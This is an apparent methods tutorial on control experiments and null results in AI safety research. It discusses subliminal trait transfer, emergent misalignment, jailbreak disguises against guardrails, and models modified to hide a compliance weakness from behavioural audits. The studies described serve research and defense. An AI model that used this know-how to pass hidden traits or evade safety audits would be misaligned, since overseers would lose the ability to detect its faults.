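Every row has far more successful students than chance would produce. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require a shared initialization, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues' results suggested. But transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student are the same model, and most students taught by a different model never rose above the controls. Some of the largest increases between Pythia models also came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary text.

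Tang and colleagues discovered that a published set of Pythia models, supposedly with different initializations, shared the same one, so they had to train new models for those comparisons. Without that check, they would have mistaken transfer between models with the same initialization for transfer between models with different ones.

Transfer between models doesn't prove that the numbers have a readable meaning. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then built random lists with the same frequencies. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the within-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A preference can therefore be transmitted partly through number frequencies, which mean nothing to a human reader but might also affect another model.

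Readable traces do seem to explain a related effect called *phantom transfer*, in which the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that preferences pass between different models in this setting even after filtering, but that people and judge models can often identify the preference by reading the data. When the teacher continued lists of numbers, Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between base models.

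Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for this difference in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts mostly like a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. The vector changes what the model says about animals, and it also changes which numbers the model picks, in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same base model can best imitate the numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it love the animal. In a different model, the corresponding vector may have no such effect on numbers. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with that trait had produced.

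### The method of training

The fine-tuning method can matter as much as the data. Many experiments use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* limits how complex that addition can be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole phenomenon of subliminal learning to LoRA.

Feng and colleagues compared training methods on one dataset from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalizing large changes to the weights also made transfer much stronger in high-rank students, as did using more unique examples. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia with all the weights trained. LoRA therefore strengthens the effect in many settings but isn't necessary for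 it.

### What each design leaves unmatched

The insecure-code experiments fine-tune the same base model on different datasets, so they can show which feature of the data matters. The cross-model experiments keep the data fixed and change the student's base model to test whether the effect depends on it matching the teacher's.

Even with a fixed base model, it is hard to change only one feature of a dataset. The educational dataset changes the apparent intent by adding words to the request, and those words can later act as a cue, as they did in GPT-4.1. Comparisons between subjects have a similar problem, because bad medical advice differs from insecure code in format as well as content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the same content written as advice and as code, and found that the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Some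 of the apparent difference between harmful subjects may therefore come from the format of the examples.

The control data may also be less neutral than it seems. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on appropriate advice about keeping and sharing research data. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about users' private data rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, but the rate on the eight standard questions stayed below 1%. A control model trained on such data would therefore pass the usual test despite having a serious fault.

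With fixed data, the main unmatched factor is the student's ability to pick up a trait this way. Tang and colleagues measured this ability with checkpoints from different stages of a model's original training, using students that learned from the teacher's word probabilities instead of lists of numbers. Teachers from step 2,000 passed a preference to later students. Later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000.

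When a student fails to learn a trait from a teacher with a different base model, the signal may be specific to the teacher's model, or the student may be generally poor at learning such traits. Researchers can check this by also training the student on data from a teacher that shares its base model. If the student learns the trait from that teacher but not from the first, a general inability to learn such traits cannot explain the failure.

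## How can a null result on the control be trusted?

Every dissociation control depends on a null result. A method passes an absent-property control if it detects nothing, and an absent-rival control works only if the researcher finds no sign of the rival. In the guardrail study, for example, Zhang and colleagues treated two checkpoints as insensitive to images because adding an image did not significantly change their refusals.

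But "not significant" only means that the data are compatible with no effect. The same data may also be compatible with a large one.

### What 100 prompts can show

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether attaching an image makes a control checkpoint refuse more often, and sends it 100 prompts, each with and without the image. With the image, the model refuses 15 prompts it answered without it and answers 8 it refused without it, so the refusal rate is 7 percentage points higher with the image.

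The usual test for paired results like these is McNemar's test, which ignores the 77 prompts where nothing changed. If the image had no effect, each of the 23 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would then be about 21%. This is the p-value, and because it is above the customary 5%, the rise is not statistically significant.

A confidence interval is more useful, because it gives the range of effects that fit the data. The standard error here is √(15 + 8 − 7²/100), or about 4.7 points, so a rough 95% interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 4.7, from −2 to +16 points. The researcher has therefore not shown that the image has no effect, since the best estimate is a rise of 7 points and the true rise could be twice that.

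Now suppose that the same image raises refusals by 43 points when a defense is running on this checkpoint. A rival explanation that can account for at most about 16 points is too small to explain the whole increase, so the null result is good enough here, provided that the two effects are on the same scale and the image doesn't interact with the defense.

More prompts narrow the interval, but slowly. If the proportions stay the same, it takes four times as many prompts to halve the width:

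| Prompts | Change to refusal | Change away | Rise in refusals | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 8 | 7 points | −2 to +16 |
| 400 | 60 | 32 | 7 points | +2 to +12 |
| 1,600 | 240 | 128 | 7 points | +5 to +9 |

The test with 400 prompts is a better control, even though the rise becomes significant and the checkpoint no longer looks free of the rival. It limits the rival's effect to about 12 points, compared with 16 in the smaller test. So a small but significant rival effect can be more reassuring than a non-significant one from a test that was too small.

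A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real effect. If the true rise is 7 points, a test with 100 prompts will produce a significant result less than a third of the time. The same test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 13 points. Researchers can report this minimum detectable effect alongside every null result, as Zhang and Yao (2026) do in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, a study of models that predict emotional responses to sound.

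One null in the guardrail study is ECSO's 3-point benefit against disguise A on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite under the deployable protocol. The 95% interval for the change in attack success ran from −13 to +7 points, so ECSO may prevent a fair number of harmful answers, or it may cause some. The data do rule out a benefit close to the 63 points measured with the plain request. Zhang and colleagues describe this null and three others as uninformative about the direction of the effect, which is fair.

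### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

It is a mistake to conclude that two checkpoints differ because an effect is significant on the target and not on the control. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern wrote a 2006 article about this mistake, and Gelman gives a simple example in a blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant. Another estimates 10 with the same standard error, which is not. The difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be chance. If a backdoor detector gave these readings on a suspect model and a clean one, a researcher could not yet conclude that it distinguishes between them.

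The problem extends beyond p-values close to 5%. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that two runs of the same experiment can easily give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. The estimates behind those values differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of their difference. The image example had a p-value of 0.21, so a repeat might well look like strong evidence of an effect.

Many published studies make this mistake. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers had reason to compare two effects. The researchers tested the difference in 78 of these articles, and in the other 79 they only reported that one effect was significant and the other was not. Most of the errors involved an experimental condition and a control condition, such as a drug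 and a placebo. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have supported the claim in about a third of the 79 articles, but they could not tell in the rest.

The correct procedure is to estimate the difference between the two effects and put an interval around it. Statisticians call this an interaction test. In the image example, suppose that with the defense running, 48 prompts change to refusal and 5 change away, which gives the rise of 43 points. Its standard error is about 5.9 points. If the researcher used separate sets of prompts for the two tests, then:

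- the difference between the effects is 43 − 7 = 36 points;
- its standard error is √(5.9² + 4.7²), or about 7.5 points;
- its 95% interval runs from about 21 to 51 points.

The image therefore raises refusals by at least 21 points more with the defense than without it. If the researcher used the same prompts in both cases, a paired calculation would be better, because some prompts are more likely to be refused than others under every condition.

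Zhang and colleagues faced this issue when they compared ECSO's benefit with and without the plain request. They first collected the two sets of results on different days, so they could not pair them. They then collected both again in a single run, using the same disguised prompts, for four combinations of hosted model and disguise. The difference in benefit remained in all four, at 23 to 49 points, compared with 33 to 60 in the original data. This is much better evidence that the plain request mattered than finding that one benefit was significant and the other was not.

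### Testing whether an effect is close to zero

According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, short of measuring the entire population. But researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that an effect is too small to matter. They start by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter and then check whether the data rule that out, whereas in an ordinary test they look for evidence against the assumption that there is no effect.

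The standard version uses two one-sided tests:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Test whether the true effect is above the negative margin.
3. Test whether it is below the positive margin.
4. If both tests are significant at 5%, conclude that the effect lies within the margin.

The last step gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. For the original 100 prompts, that interval runs from about −1 to +15 points, so the control would fail with a margin of 10 points and pass with a margin of 20. A researcher who had chosen 10 would have to call the result inconclusive, because the data neither show an effect nor rule out one large enough to matter.

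Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin in advance. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the margin can matter. The paper tests ten pairs of designs for equal performance, in models that send each token to a few of many smaller networks. Five pairs passed with the strictest margin, and all ten passed with a margin 50% larger. A researcher who chose between those margins after seeing the results could decide whether to report five pairs as equivalent or all ten.

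The margin for a dissociation control should depend on the size of the effect that the rival is supposed to explain. A rival whose own effect is below 20 points could not explain even half of a 43-point effect, so 20 is a defensible margin there, but it would be useless for a 15-point effect. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses the same reasoning to set a 5-point margin for differences among eight models in one group, because 30 to 48 points separate them from the next group.

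An effect can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for four of the 12 models in this analysis, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. On a control checkpoint, a result like this would mean that the rival effect exists but is small.

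Researchers sometimes treat a non-significant difference as a successful equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) discusses this in connection with claims that compression does not reduce a model's accuracy. If non-significance were enough, a developer could support such a claim by using fewer test questions, because a small enough test never detects a difference. An equivalence test gives developers a reason to use more questions, because only a precise measurement can pass.

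### Measurements that had no room to change

A narrow interval around zero can still mislead if the outcome had little room to change. A measure shows a *floor effect* when it is already too low to fall much, and a *ceiling effect* when it is already too high to rise much. A checkpoint that already refuses 98 of 100 prompts would pass a strict equivalence test, even if images strongly affect it on other requests.

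Zhang and colleagues found a floor effect when they tested whether WildGuard could stop harmful requests presented as images. For one of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests and none of the images, but attack success barely reflected this difference. The model refused most of the requests without any help, so attack success with no defense was only 3% for text and 6% for images. With WildGuard, it fell by similar amounts, to 0% and 4%. The researchers therefore reported the number of blocks for this model instead.

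Before testing for equivalence, researchers should remove cases where the outcome has no room to change. *NOLLI* did this by leaving out models at the floor. A model that can solve almost no puzzles in either language would easily pass the equivalence test, but its result wouldn't show that the two versions are equally difficult.

### Did the experimental change take place?

A null result is also worthless if the intended change never happened, for instance because an image failed to load. A *manipulation check* tests whether the change took place and could have affected the outcome.

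The guardrail study offers an example in SemanticSmooth, a defense that paraphrases a request in several ways, has the model answer each version, and selects an answer by majority vote. The step that takes the vote also reads the request. When the researchers gave that step the plain request instead of the disguised one, attack success changed by 1 to 3 points, and none of the changes was significant. With WildGuard, the plain request had reduced attack success by 24 to 47 points.

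One possible explanation for the null result was that the new text never reached the vote. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the final answers with and without it. The answers differed for 96 of 100 requests on InternVL3-8B and for all 100 on Pixtral-12B, but the new answers were almost always as harmful or harmless as the ones they replaced. This is expected, because the plain request could only affect which of the model's existing answers the defense selected.

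The check would be stronger with a baseline, because some models give different answers to identical inputs. When the researchers repeated a test on GPT-4o-mini, none of the 100 answers matched the first run. The baseline would be the number of answers that change between two runs of SemanticSmooth with the *disguised* text. Comparing it with the 96 and 100 changes would show how many of them the plain request had caused.

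Floor effects matter here too. With disguise A, SemanticSmooth had already reduced attack success to 2%, so the plain request could hardly have reduced it further. The evidence comes mainly from disguise B, where attack success was 30% on one checkpoint and 47% on the other. Those rates had plenty of room to fall, but the plain request did not reduce them.

### A leak that failed

Manipulation checks are most valuable when researchers specify in advance what counts as failure. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) does this for an audit of benchmark contamination. The audit compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on reworded versions that keep the facts and the answer. If the model does much better on the published wording, it may have seen the questions during training.

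Opoku and Banahene contaminated some models on purpose to find out what the audit can detect. In one study, they fine-tuned a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on a mixture that included 100 published questions and their answers from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They kept another 100 questions out of the training data as a control. The study would end unless a manipulation check showed that accuracy on the leaked questions had risen by at least 5 points relative to the control questions.

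Accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 46% to 28%, while accuracy on the others rose from 40% to 44%. The difference between these changes was −22 points, and the check required +5. Opoku and Banahene concluded that they had not planted any contamination. They drew no conclusion about whether the benefit of a leak carries over to reworded questions, and withheld the figures they had planned to report on it.

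The cause was a mismatch between training and scoring. Each training example ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A", but the scoring program measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option, without ever showing it a list of lettered options. Training had mostly taught the model to prefer the first option, which it now chose on 68% of the leaked questions. Training had looked successful because the training error fell from 1.01 to 0.16. Without the check, the researchers might have taken the results as evidence about contamination.

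They then reran the study with one change, replacing the letter with the text of the correct answer. This time the check came out at +49 points. They disclose that the rerun broke their original plan, which ruled out further studies on ARC whatever happened. They argue that the two programs alone prove the fault, and invite readers who disagree to treat the failed study as the result.

The audit found no clear difference between the published and reworded questions even with the leak in place (−2 points, with an interval from −11 to +7). The model had memorized the correct answer options, which the rewording left unchanged, so it answered all 100 leaked questions and 98% of the reworded versions correctly. A successful manipulation check therefore shows that the cause was present, but not that the measure can detect it. When Opoku and Banahene also reworded the options, the leak raised accuracy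 on these versions by about 20 points, averaged over four training runs.

They also ran a sham version with the same fine-tuning but no leaked questions. The largest difference between the two groups was 2 points, within the 5-point limit they had set for calling the procedure clean. But they applied that limit only to the estimates, and the widest interval ran from about −15 to +13 points. The sham run therefore shows that fine-tuning alone is very unlikely to produce a 49-point effect, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning alone changes accuracy by less than 5 points.

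### When the control is too small

CleanScore also shows how an imprecise control can weaken an otherwise adequate test. Rewording a question may make it slightly harder even for a model that has never seen it. To measure this effect, Opoku and Banahene wrote new, unpublished questions and reworded those as well. The new questions are a negative control because no model can have memorized them.

The audit tested five open models on 200 questions each from ARC and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It would report contamination only if a model did significantly better on the published wording and the difference remained significant after allowing for the negative control. None of the ten model-benchmark pairs met both conditions.

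Opoku and Banahene then simulated audits with a known advantage planted in the data. Without the negative control, the audit detected a 10-point advantage at least 95% of the time. The full rule, which includes the negative control, detected it only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, mainly because the negative controls contained 60 and 40 questions. The full rule also missed a 20-point advantage in more than a third of the simulated audits. The ten null results are therefore weak evidence against anything but a very large advantage.

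For one model on ARC, the 40 control questions showed a difference of −8.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Subtracting this figure without accounting for its uncertainty would have led the audit to report contamination. The final comparison can't be more precise than the control, though researchers often treat the control as a quick extra check. Opoku and Banahene recommend that the control contain at least as many questions as the main test, which seems sensible for dissociation controls too.

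### Repeated collections and many tests

The intervals so far cover only the choice of prompts, but a hosted model can also change from one day to the next. Zhang and colleagues took 18 of their measurements on more than one day under the same settings, and the attack success rates differed by 0 to 10 points, with a median of 2. This drift adds to the uncertainty if a researcher measures a defense on one day and its control on another. In the image example, adding 10 points to the upper end of the interval gives 26, still well below 43, but a rival effect of 26 points could fully explain many smaller results.

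Even measuring drift requires care. When the researchers first grouped their results by each defense's recorded settings, they found apparent changes of 43, 44 and 51 points, but these turned out to come from comparing different experiments. In some cases, one version included an extra instruction that was missing from the recorded settings.

They repeated the whole experiment for their main result, the effect of giving a defense the plain request, on the two open-weight checkpoints. The median change across the 12 gaps was 3 points, and 11 changed by no more than 10. The exception was an ECSO gap, which fell from 23 points to 10. All four SemanticSmooth gaps stayed within 8 points of zero in both rounds, and two changed sign, as one would expect from small random differences around zero.

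Researchers who run many tests also have to allow for false positives. Zhang and colleagues grouped 54 comparisons into four families and applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction within each. In a family of 12 tests, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/12, the next no higher than 0.05/11, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. After correction, 24 of the 54 comparisons remained significant.

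The correction reduces false claims that an effect exists, but it doesn't make a null result more trustworthy, because a stricter threshold makes a real effect easier to miss. The 30 comparisons that failed to reach significance therefore don't show that there was no effect. Zhang and colleagues treat two of them as support for their claim that GuardReasoner-VL works equally well on text and images. The counts of harmless requests it blocked are better evidence for this, because they differed between text and images by only 5 in 100 for harmful-looking requests and 3 in 100 for ordinary ones. To support a claim of no difference across many tests, researchers should apply the correction to equivalence tests, as *NOLLI* did for its 12 models.

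## What can be done when no suitable control checkpoint exists?

Even a very precise test needs a suitable checkpoint to run on. Outsiders cannot retrain a hosted model, so they cannot make a copy that lacks one suspected cause. They can compare it with another released model, but the two will usually differ in size, design, training data and safety training at once. Researchers therefore often keep the same model and change something else, or build a checkpoint for the purpose.

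### What a comparison between models must hold fixed

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, call everything that developers can control about training the *training recipe*. It includes the architecture, the data, the learning rate and even the random seeds. For a recipe *ψ*, the effect of one change is

effect = E[*y* with the change | *ψ*] − E[*y* without the change | *ψ*],

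where *y* is the outcome, such as the attack success rate, and E is the average over any randomness that the recipe doesn't fix. Apart from the one change, the recipe has to be the same on both sides. Copies of one model fine-tuned on matched datasets come close to this, but models from two different companies do not.

Suppose a researcher finds that models from 2026 react more strongly to images than models from 2024, and credits a new safety training method. The newer models also have different architectures and data, so any of these could be responsible. König and colleagues give a real example. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. This looks like the result of better architectures, but over the same period developers tuned their training data more closely to the benchmarks.

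Researchers could adjust for differences in training data only if they knew what the data contained, and companies often don't disclose that, even for open-weight models. Published results are also a selected sample, because some companies privately test many variants and publish only the best score. Including more model families can make an estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove these biases. If the effect differs between families, the average may also be wrong for the model the researcher cares about.

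How closely a control checkpoint must match the target depends on the claim. A checkpoint that differs in many ways can still show that an effect occurs without the rival, as the two open-weight models in the guardrail study did. A close match is essential only for subtracting one checkpoint's reading from another's or for measuring the rival's share of the effect on a particular model.

Another option is to train a closely matched pair of small models. This improves *internal validity* (whether the difference reflects a real causal effect in the models studied) but risks *external validity*, because the effect may not carry over to the large model. Using a training method that needs less compute can also change what the experiment measures. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times instead of including them once in its original training.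 The repetition makes the model memorize them more, so the experiment tends to overstate how much a normally trained model would leak.

### A sham intervention in the same model

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by comparing a model with itself, as in studies of whether language models can notice changes to their own internal activity. The ideal control for these studies would be an otherwise identical copy of the model that lacks this ability, but nobody has one.

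Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Lindsey found the pattern of activity for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average activity for other words. The experiment's prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activity while it processed the question and answered.

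At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right word about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials with the same prompt and no injection, the publicly available models made no false claims of detection. The true rate of false claims is therefore probably below about 3%, so a general tendency to claim to detect thoughts cannot explain the 20%.

But these control trials include no injection, and any injection might make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. The pattern might also have made the model likely to mention the word, with claiming to detect a thought being the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore ran another test in which the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing.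 The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) more thoroughly tested the tendency to say yes, using two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought, in 30 trials of one and 50 of the other. They then injected patterns while asking 20 plain questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Of the questions each model normally answered with no, only one per model got a yes more than 3% of the time.

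Questions that closely followed the original's format gave a very different result. In each, the researchers told Qwen that something would happen on half the trials, then asked whether it was happening. With injections at one layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

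The plain questions did not reveal most of this bias because they differed too much from the question of interest. On the original question, Qwen claimed to detect a thought 54% of the time at the same layer, averaged over several strengths. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some genuine detection remains, at least in the layers where the gap is large.

They also found an unintended difference in one of their controls. They had shown Qwen a transcript and asked whether *another* model had received a thought. In many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as it did about itself, but in some early layers it did so much less often. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But the transcript had also made the prompt much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it again answered yes less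 often, so they withdrew that interpretation.

A model that detects an injection may detect only that something has disturbed it. For example, when Qwen named the wrong word, the word was "apple" 75% of the time. To test whether the concept matters, researchers need a sham that disturbs the model without injecting a concept, usually a random pattern. Lindsey found that random patterns had to be larger than the usual concept patterns before the model detected any, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. But reversed concept patterns, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals.

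*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) explains why a random pattern of the same size is too weak a control. Most random directions are nearly at right angles to the ones a model uses, so they disturb it less and make the real intervention look more distinctive than it is. Ferrara's solution is to adjust the random pattern until it changes the model's next-word probabilities as much as the real intervention does.

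This match is hard to achieve, and Ferrara's experiment has a properly matched random control for one model out of eight. In that model, Qwen2.5-7B, the random pattern changed the probabilities by 0.231 on a standard scale and the real intervention changed them by 0.234. For Mistral-7B, the random pattern's effect was about 40% too large, and for the other six models Ferrara matched only the size.

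The mismatch matters little here, because no model reliably distinguished altered runs from ordinary ones. In 11,216 pairs of runs on the first two models, the altered run had a 50.07% chance of getting the higher detection score, with ties counting as half, compared with 50% for guessing. This null result is more credible because the positive control, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara had trained to report such changes, classified all 100 altered and all 100 ordinary runs correctly. But the eight models have at most 15 billion parameters, and the interventions did not inject known concepts, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on larger models.

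A sham intervention can rule out causes it shares with the real one, such as question wording or the amount of disruption, but not side effects unique to the real one. The result also may not apply to other models. Outsiders can't alter the internal activity of most hosted models, but they can still make sham versions of components outside the model, such as a dummy filter.

### A neutral change to the prompt

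Anyone who can send prompts to a hosted model can edit a prompt and see whether the answer changes. Researchers often test for bias by changing a patient's gender in a medical question and counting how many answers change. But those changes may not reflect bias, because the model might change some of its answers after any edit.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. They compared swapping all the gendered words with paraphrasing one sentence, and matched the share of the text that each edit changed:

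| Model | Answers changed by the gender swap | Answers changed by the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-billion-parameter version | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 7.4% | 6.0% |

Without the paraphrases, the smaller model's 14.9% rate of changed answers would look like strong evidence of gender bias. The difference of 0.8 points is not significant, and its p-value implies a rough 95% interval of −2 to +3 points. Gender may therefore have some effect on the smaller model, but most of the changed answers are not evidence of it. On the larger model, the difference of 1.4 points is significant but small.

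The paraphrase has to be the same size as the edit because larger edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased between 5% and 60% of the text in 100 patient descriptions and asked a small Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. The smallest paraphrases changed 6% of its answers and the largest changed 14%.

As a simpler control, they also added an irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. Rewriting the descriptions in more colorful language changed 26 more answers per 100 than adding this sentence did, but only 17 more than a matched paraphrase. On a larger Llama model, the differences were 10 and 2. A researcher who used only the added sentence as a control would have overestimated the effect of style.

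The team used matched paraphrases to recheck an earlier study, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. Repeating the unedited prompt was not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than the model's ordinary variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

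The method can detect a strong effect. When the question was whether the patient was male, the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than the paraphrase did. With only 100 patients, though, the method could easily miss a weak effect.

Counting changed answers also ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose a paraphrase and a gender swap each change 14 answers in 100. The paraphrase might add seven referrals to a specialist and remove seven, while changing men to women removes 14. The counts would be equal even though the model would be biased against women.

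In another test, Yang and colleagues measured the direction of the effect when models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. For the larger of two Qwen models, swapping the gender in a biography changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing it did. But changing a man's biography to a woman's consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by about 40%.

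A matched paraphrase can show whether general sensitivity to wording is enough to explain an effect. However, the paraphrase itself may not be neutral, because a small change in a medical description may alter its emphasis. This would raise the baseline and could hide a real effect of gender.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians instead. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points when the researchers made patients' descriptions more colorful. Because some edits might have changed the medical facts, they then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit. In those cases, averaged over changes of gender and tone, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13, while the physicians' rose by 0.8.

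The physicians were stable partly because the researchers selected cases for that stability. The models' losses still suggest that the models react to changes that physicians disregard. But the study had no paraphrase baseline, so it can't show whether gender and tone matter more than any other change of wording.

### A checkpoint built for the purpose

An auditor may want to know whether a test can find a hidden weakness, but nobody knows in advance whether a released model has one. Researchers can instead add the weakness to a model and compare the result with the original.

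Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, did this with three small open-weight models. The modified versions refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply after a small change to their internal activity. The team ran the same audits on each original and its modified version:

| Audit | Gemma 2 2B, original → modified | Llama 3.2 3B, original → modified | Qwen 2.5 3B, original → modified |
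|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Harmful answers after a small, targeted change to internal activity | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Average steps of harmful fine-tuning before 80% of answers were harmful | 10 → 5 | 17 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

The modified models looked at least as safe as the originals on direct requests, and a probe that read their internal activity without changing it gave nearly the same result for both. Only the audits that interfered with the models exposed the weakness. Random changes to internal activity produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time. Ferrara's objection applies to these random changes because they matched the targeted changes in size but not in effect. However, the comparison with the original models doesn't depend on them.

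The originals are good matches because each pair has the same design and started from the same weights. They work less well as negative controls. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 48% of requests after the targeted change, so it already had much of the weakness.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that auditors have to intervene on a model and not only observe it. Their results support this well for audits with fixed prompts, including standard jailbreaks, which showed no consistent difference between the original and modified models. But when they ran an automated search for adversarial text on the Llama pair, it succeeded on 13 of 25 requests with the modified model and 4 of 25 with the original, so a strong enough prompt attack can also reveal the difference.

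A purpose-built checkpoint can prove that an audit misses a particular weakness, but not that the weakness is common. The team also audited four released models with safety training, and none showed a large difference between targeted and random changes. The clearest difference was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a targeted change and 8 after a random one. An audit that catches a weakness built into a checkpoint may still miss one that arises naturally, a limitation shared with other deliberately altered test models.

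### Choosing a control and recording its predictions

Researchers can choose a control in five steps:

1. **Name the rival.** Write down the claim, one rival explanation, and where the rival would act: in the model's training, in the prompt, in the intervention or in the measuring tool.
2. **Choose the closest available control.** With the means to train models, use matched fine-tunes or clean models, or a network with random weights if the claim is about what training taught the model. With access only to a model's internal activity, use a sham intervention. With access only to prompts, use a neutral edit or a dummy version of the outside component. If the doubt is about the tool, use a purpose-built checkpoint.
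3. **Check the match.** Before looking at the main result, measure whatever the control is supposed to share with the real test, such as the length of the prompt, the size of the edit or the amount of disruption.
4. **Record the predictions as numbers.** Write down the range of results that each explanation predicts, the range that would be inconclusive, and the manipulation check that would invalidate the run.
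5. **Save the record with a date, then run the test.** List every control considered and report every one tried.

For example, suppose the developer from the first section can only access the original chatbot as a hosted model. The line "A safety system is monitoring this conversation" reduced harmful answers from 40% to 18%. The developer thinks the mention of monitoring caused this, but any extra sentence might have had the same effect. A suitable control is "A web browser is displaying this conversation", which has the same number of words and a similar structure.

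Before the run, the developer records that the rate of harmful answers should stay above 35% if the mention of monitoring matters, and fall below 23% if any sentence would have the same effect. A rate in between would suggest that both contribute, or that the test was too imprecise to tell. With 400 requests, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5 points, so a result of 38% would favor the developer's explanation but would not rule out a true rate slightly below 35%. The developer would then run more requests before claiming that the prediction had held.
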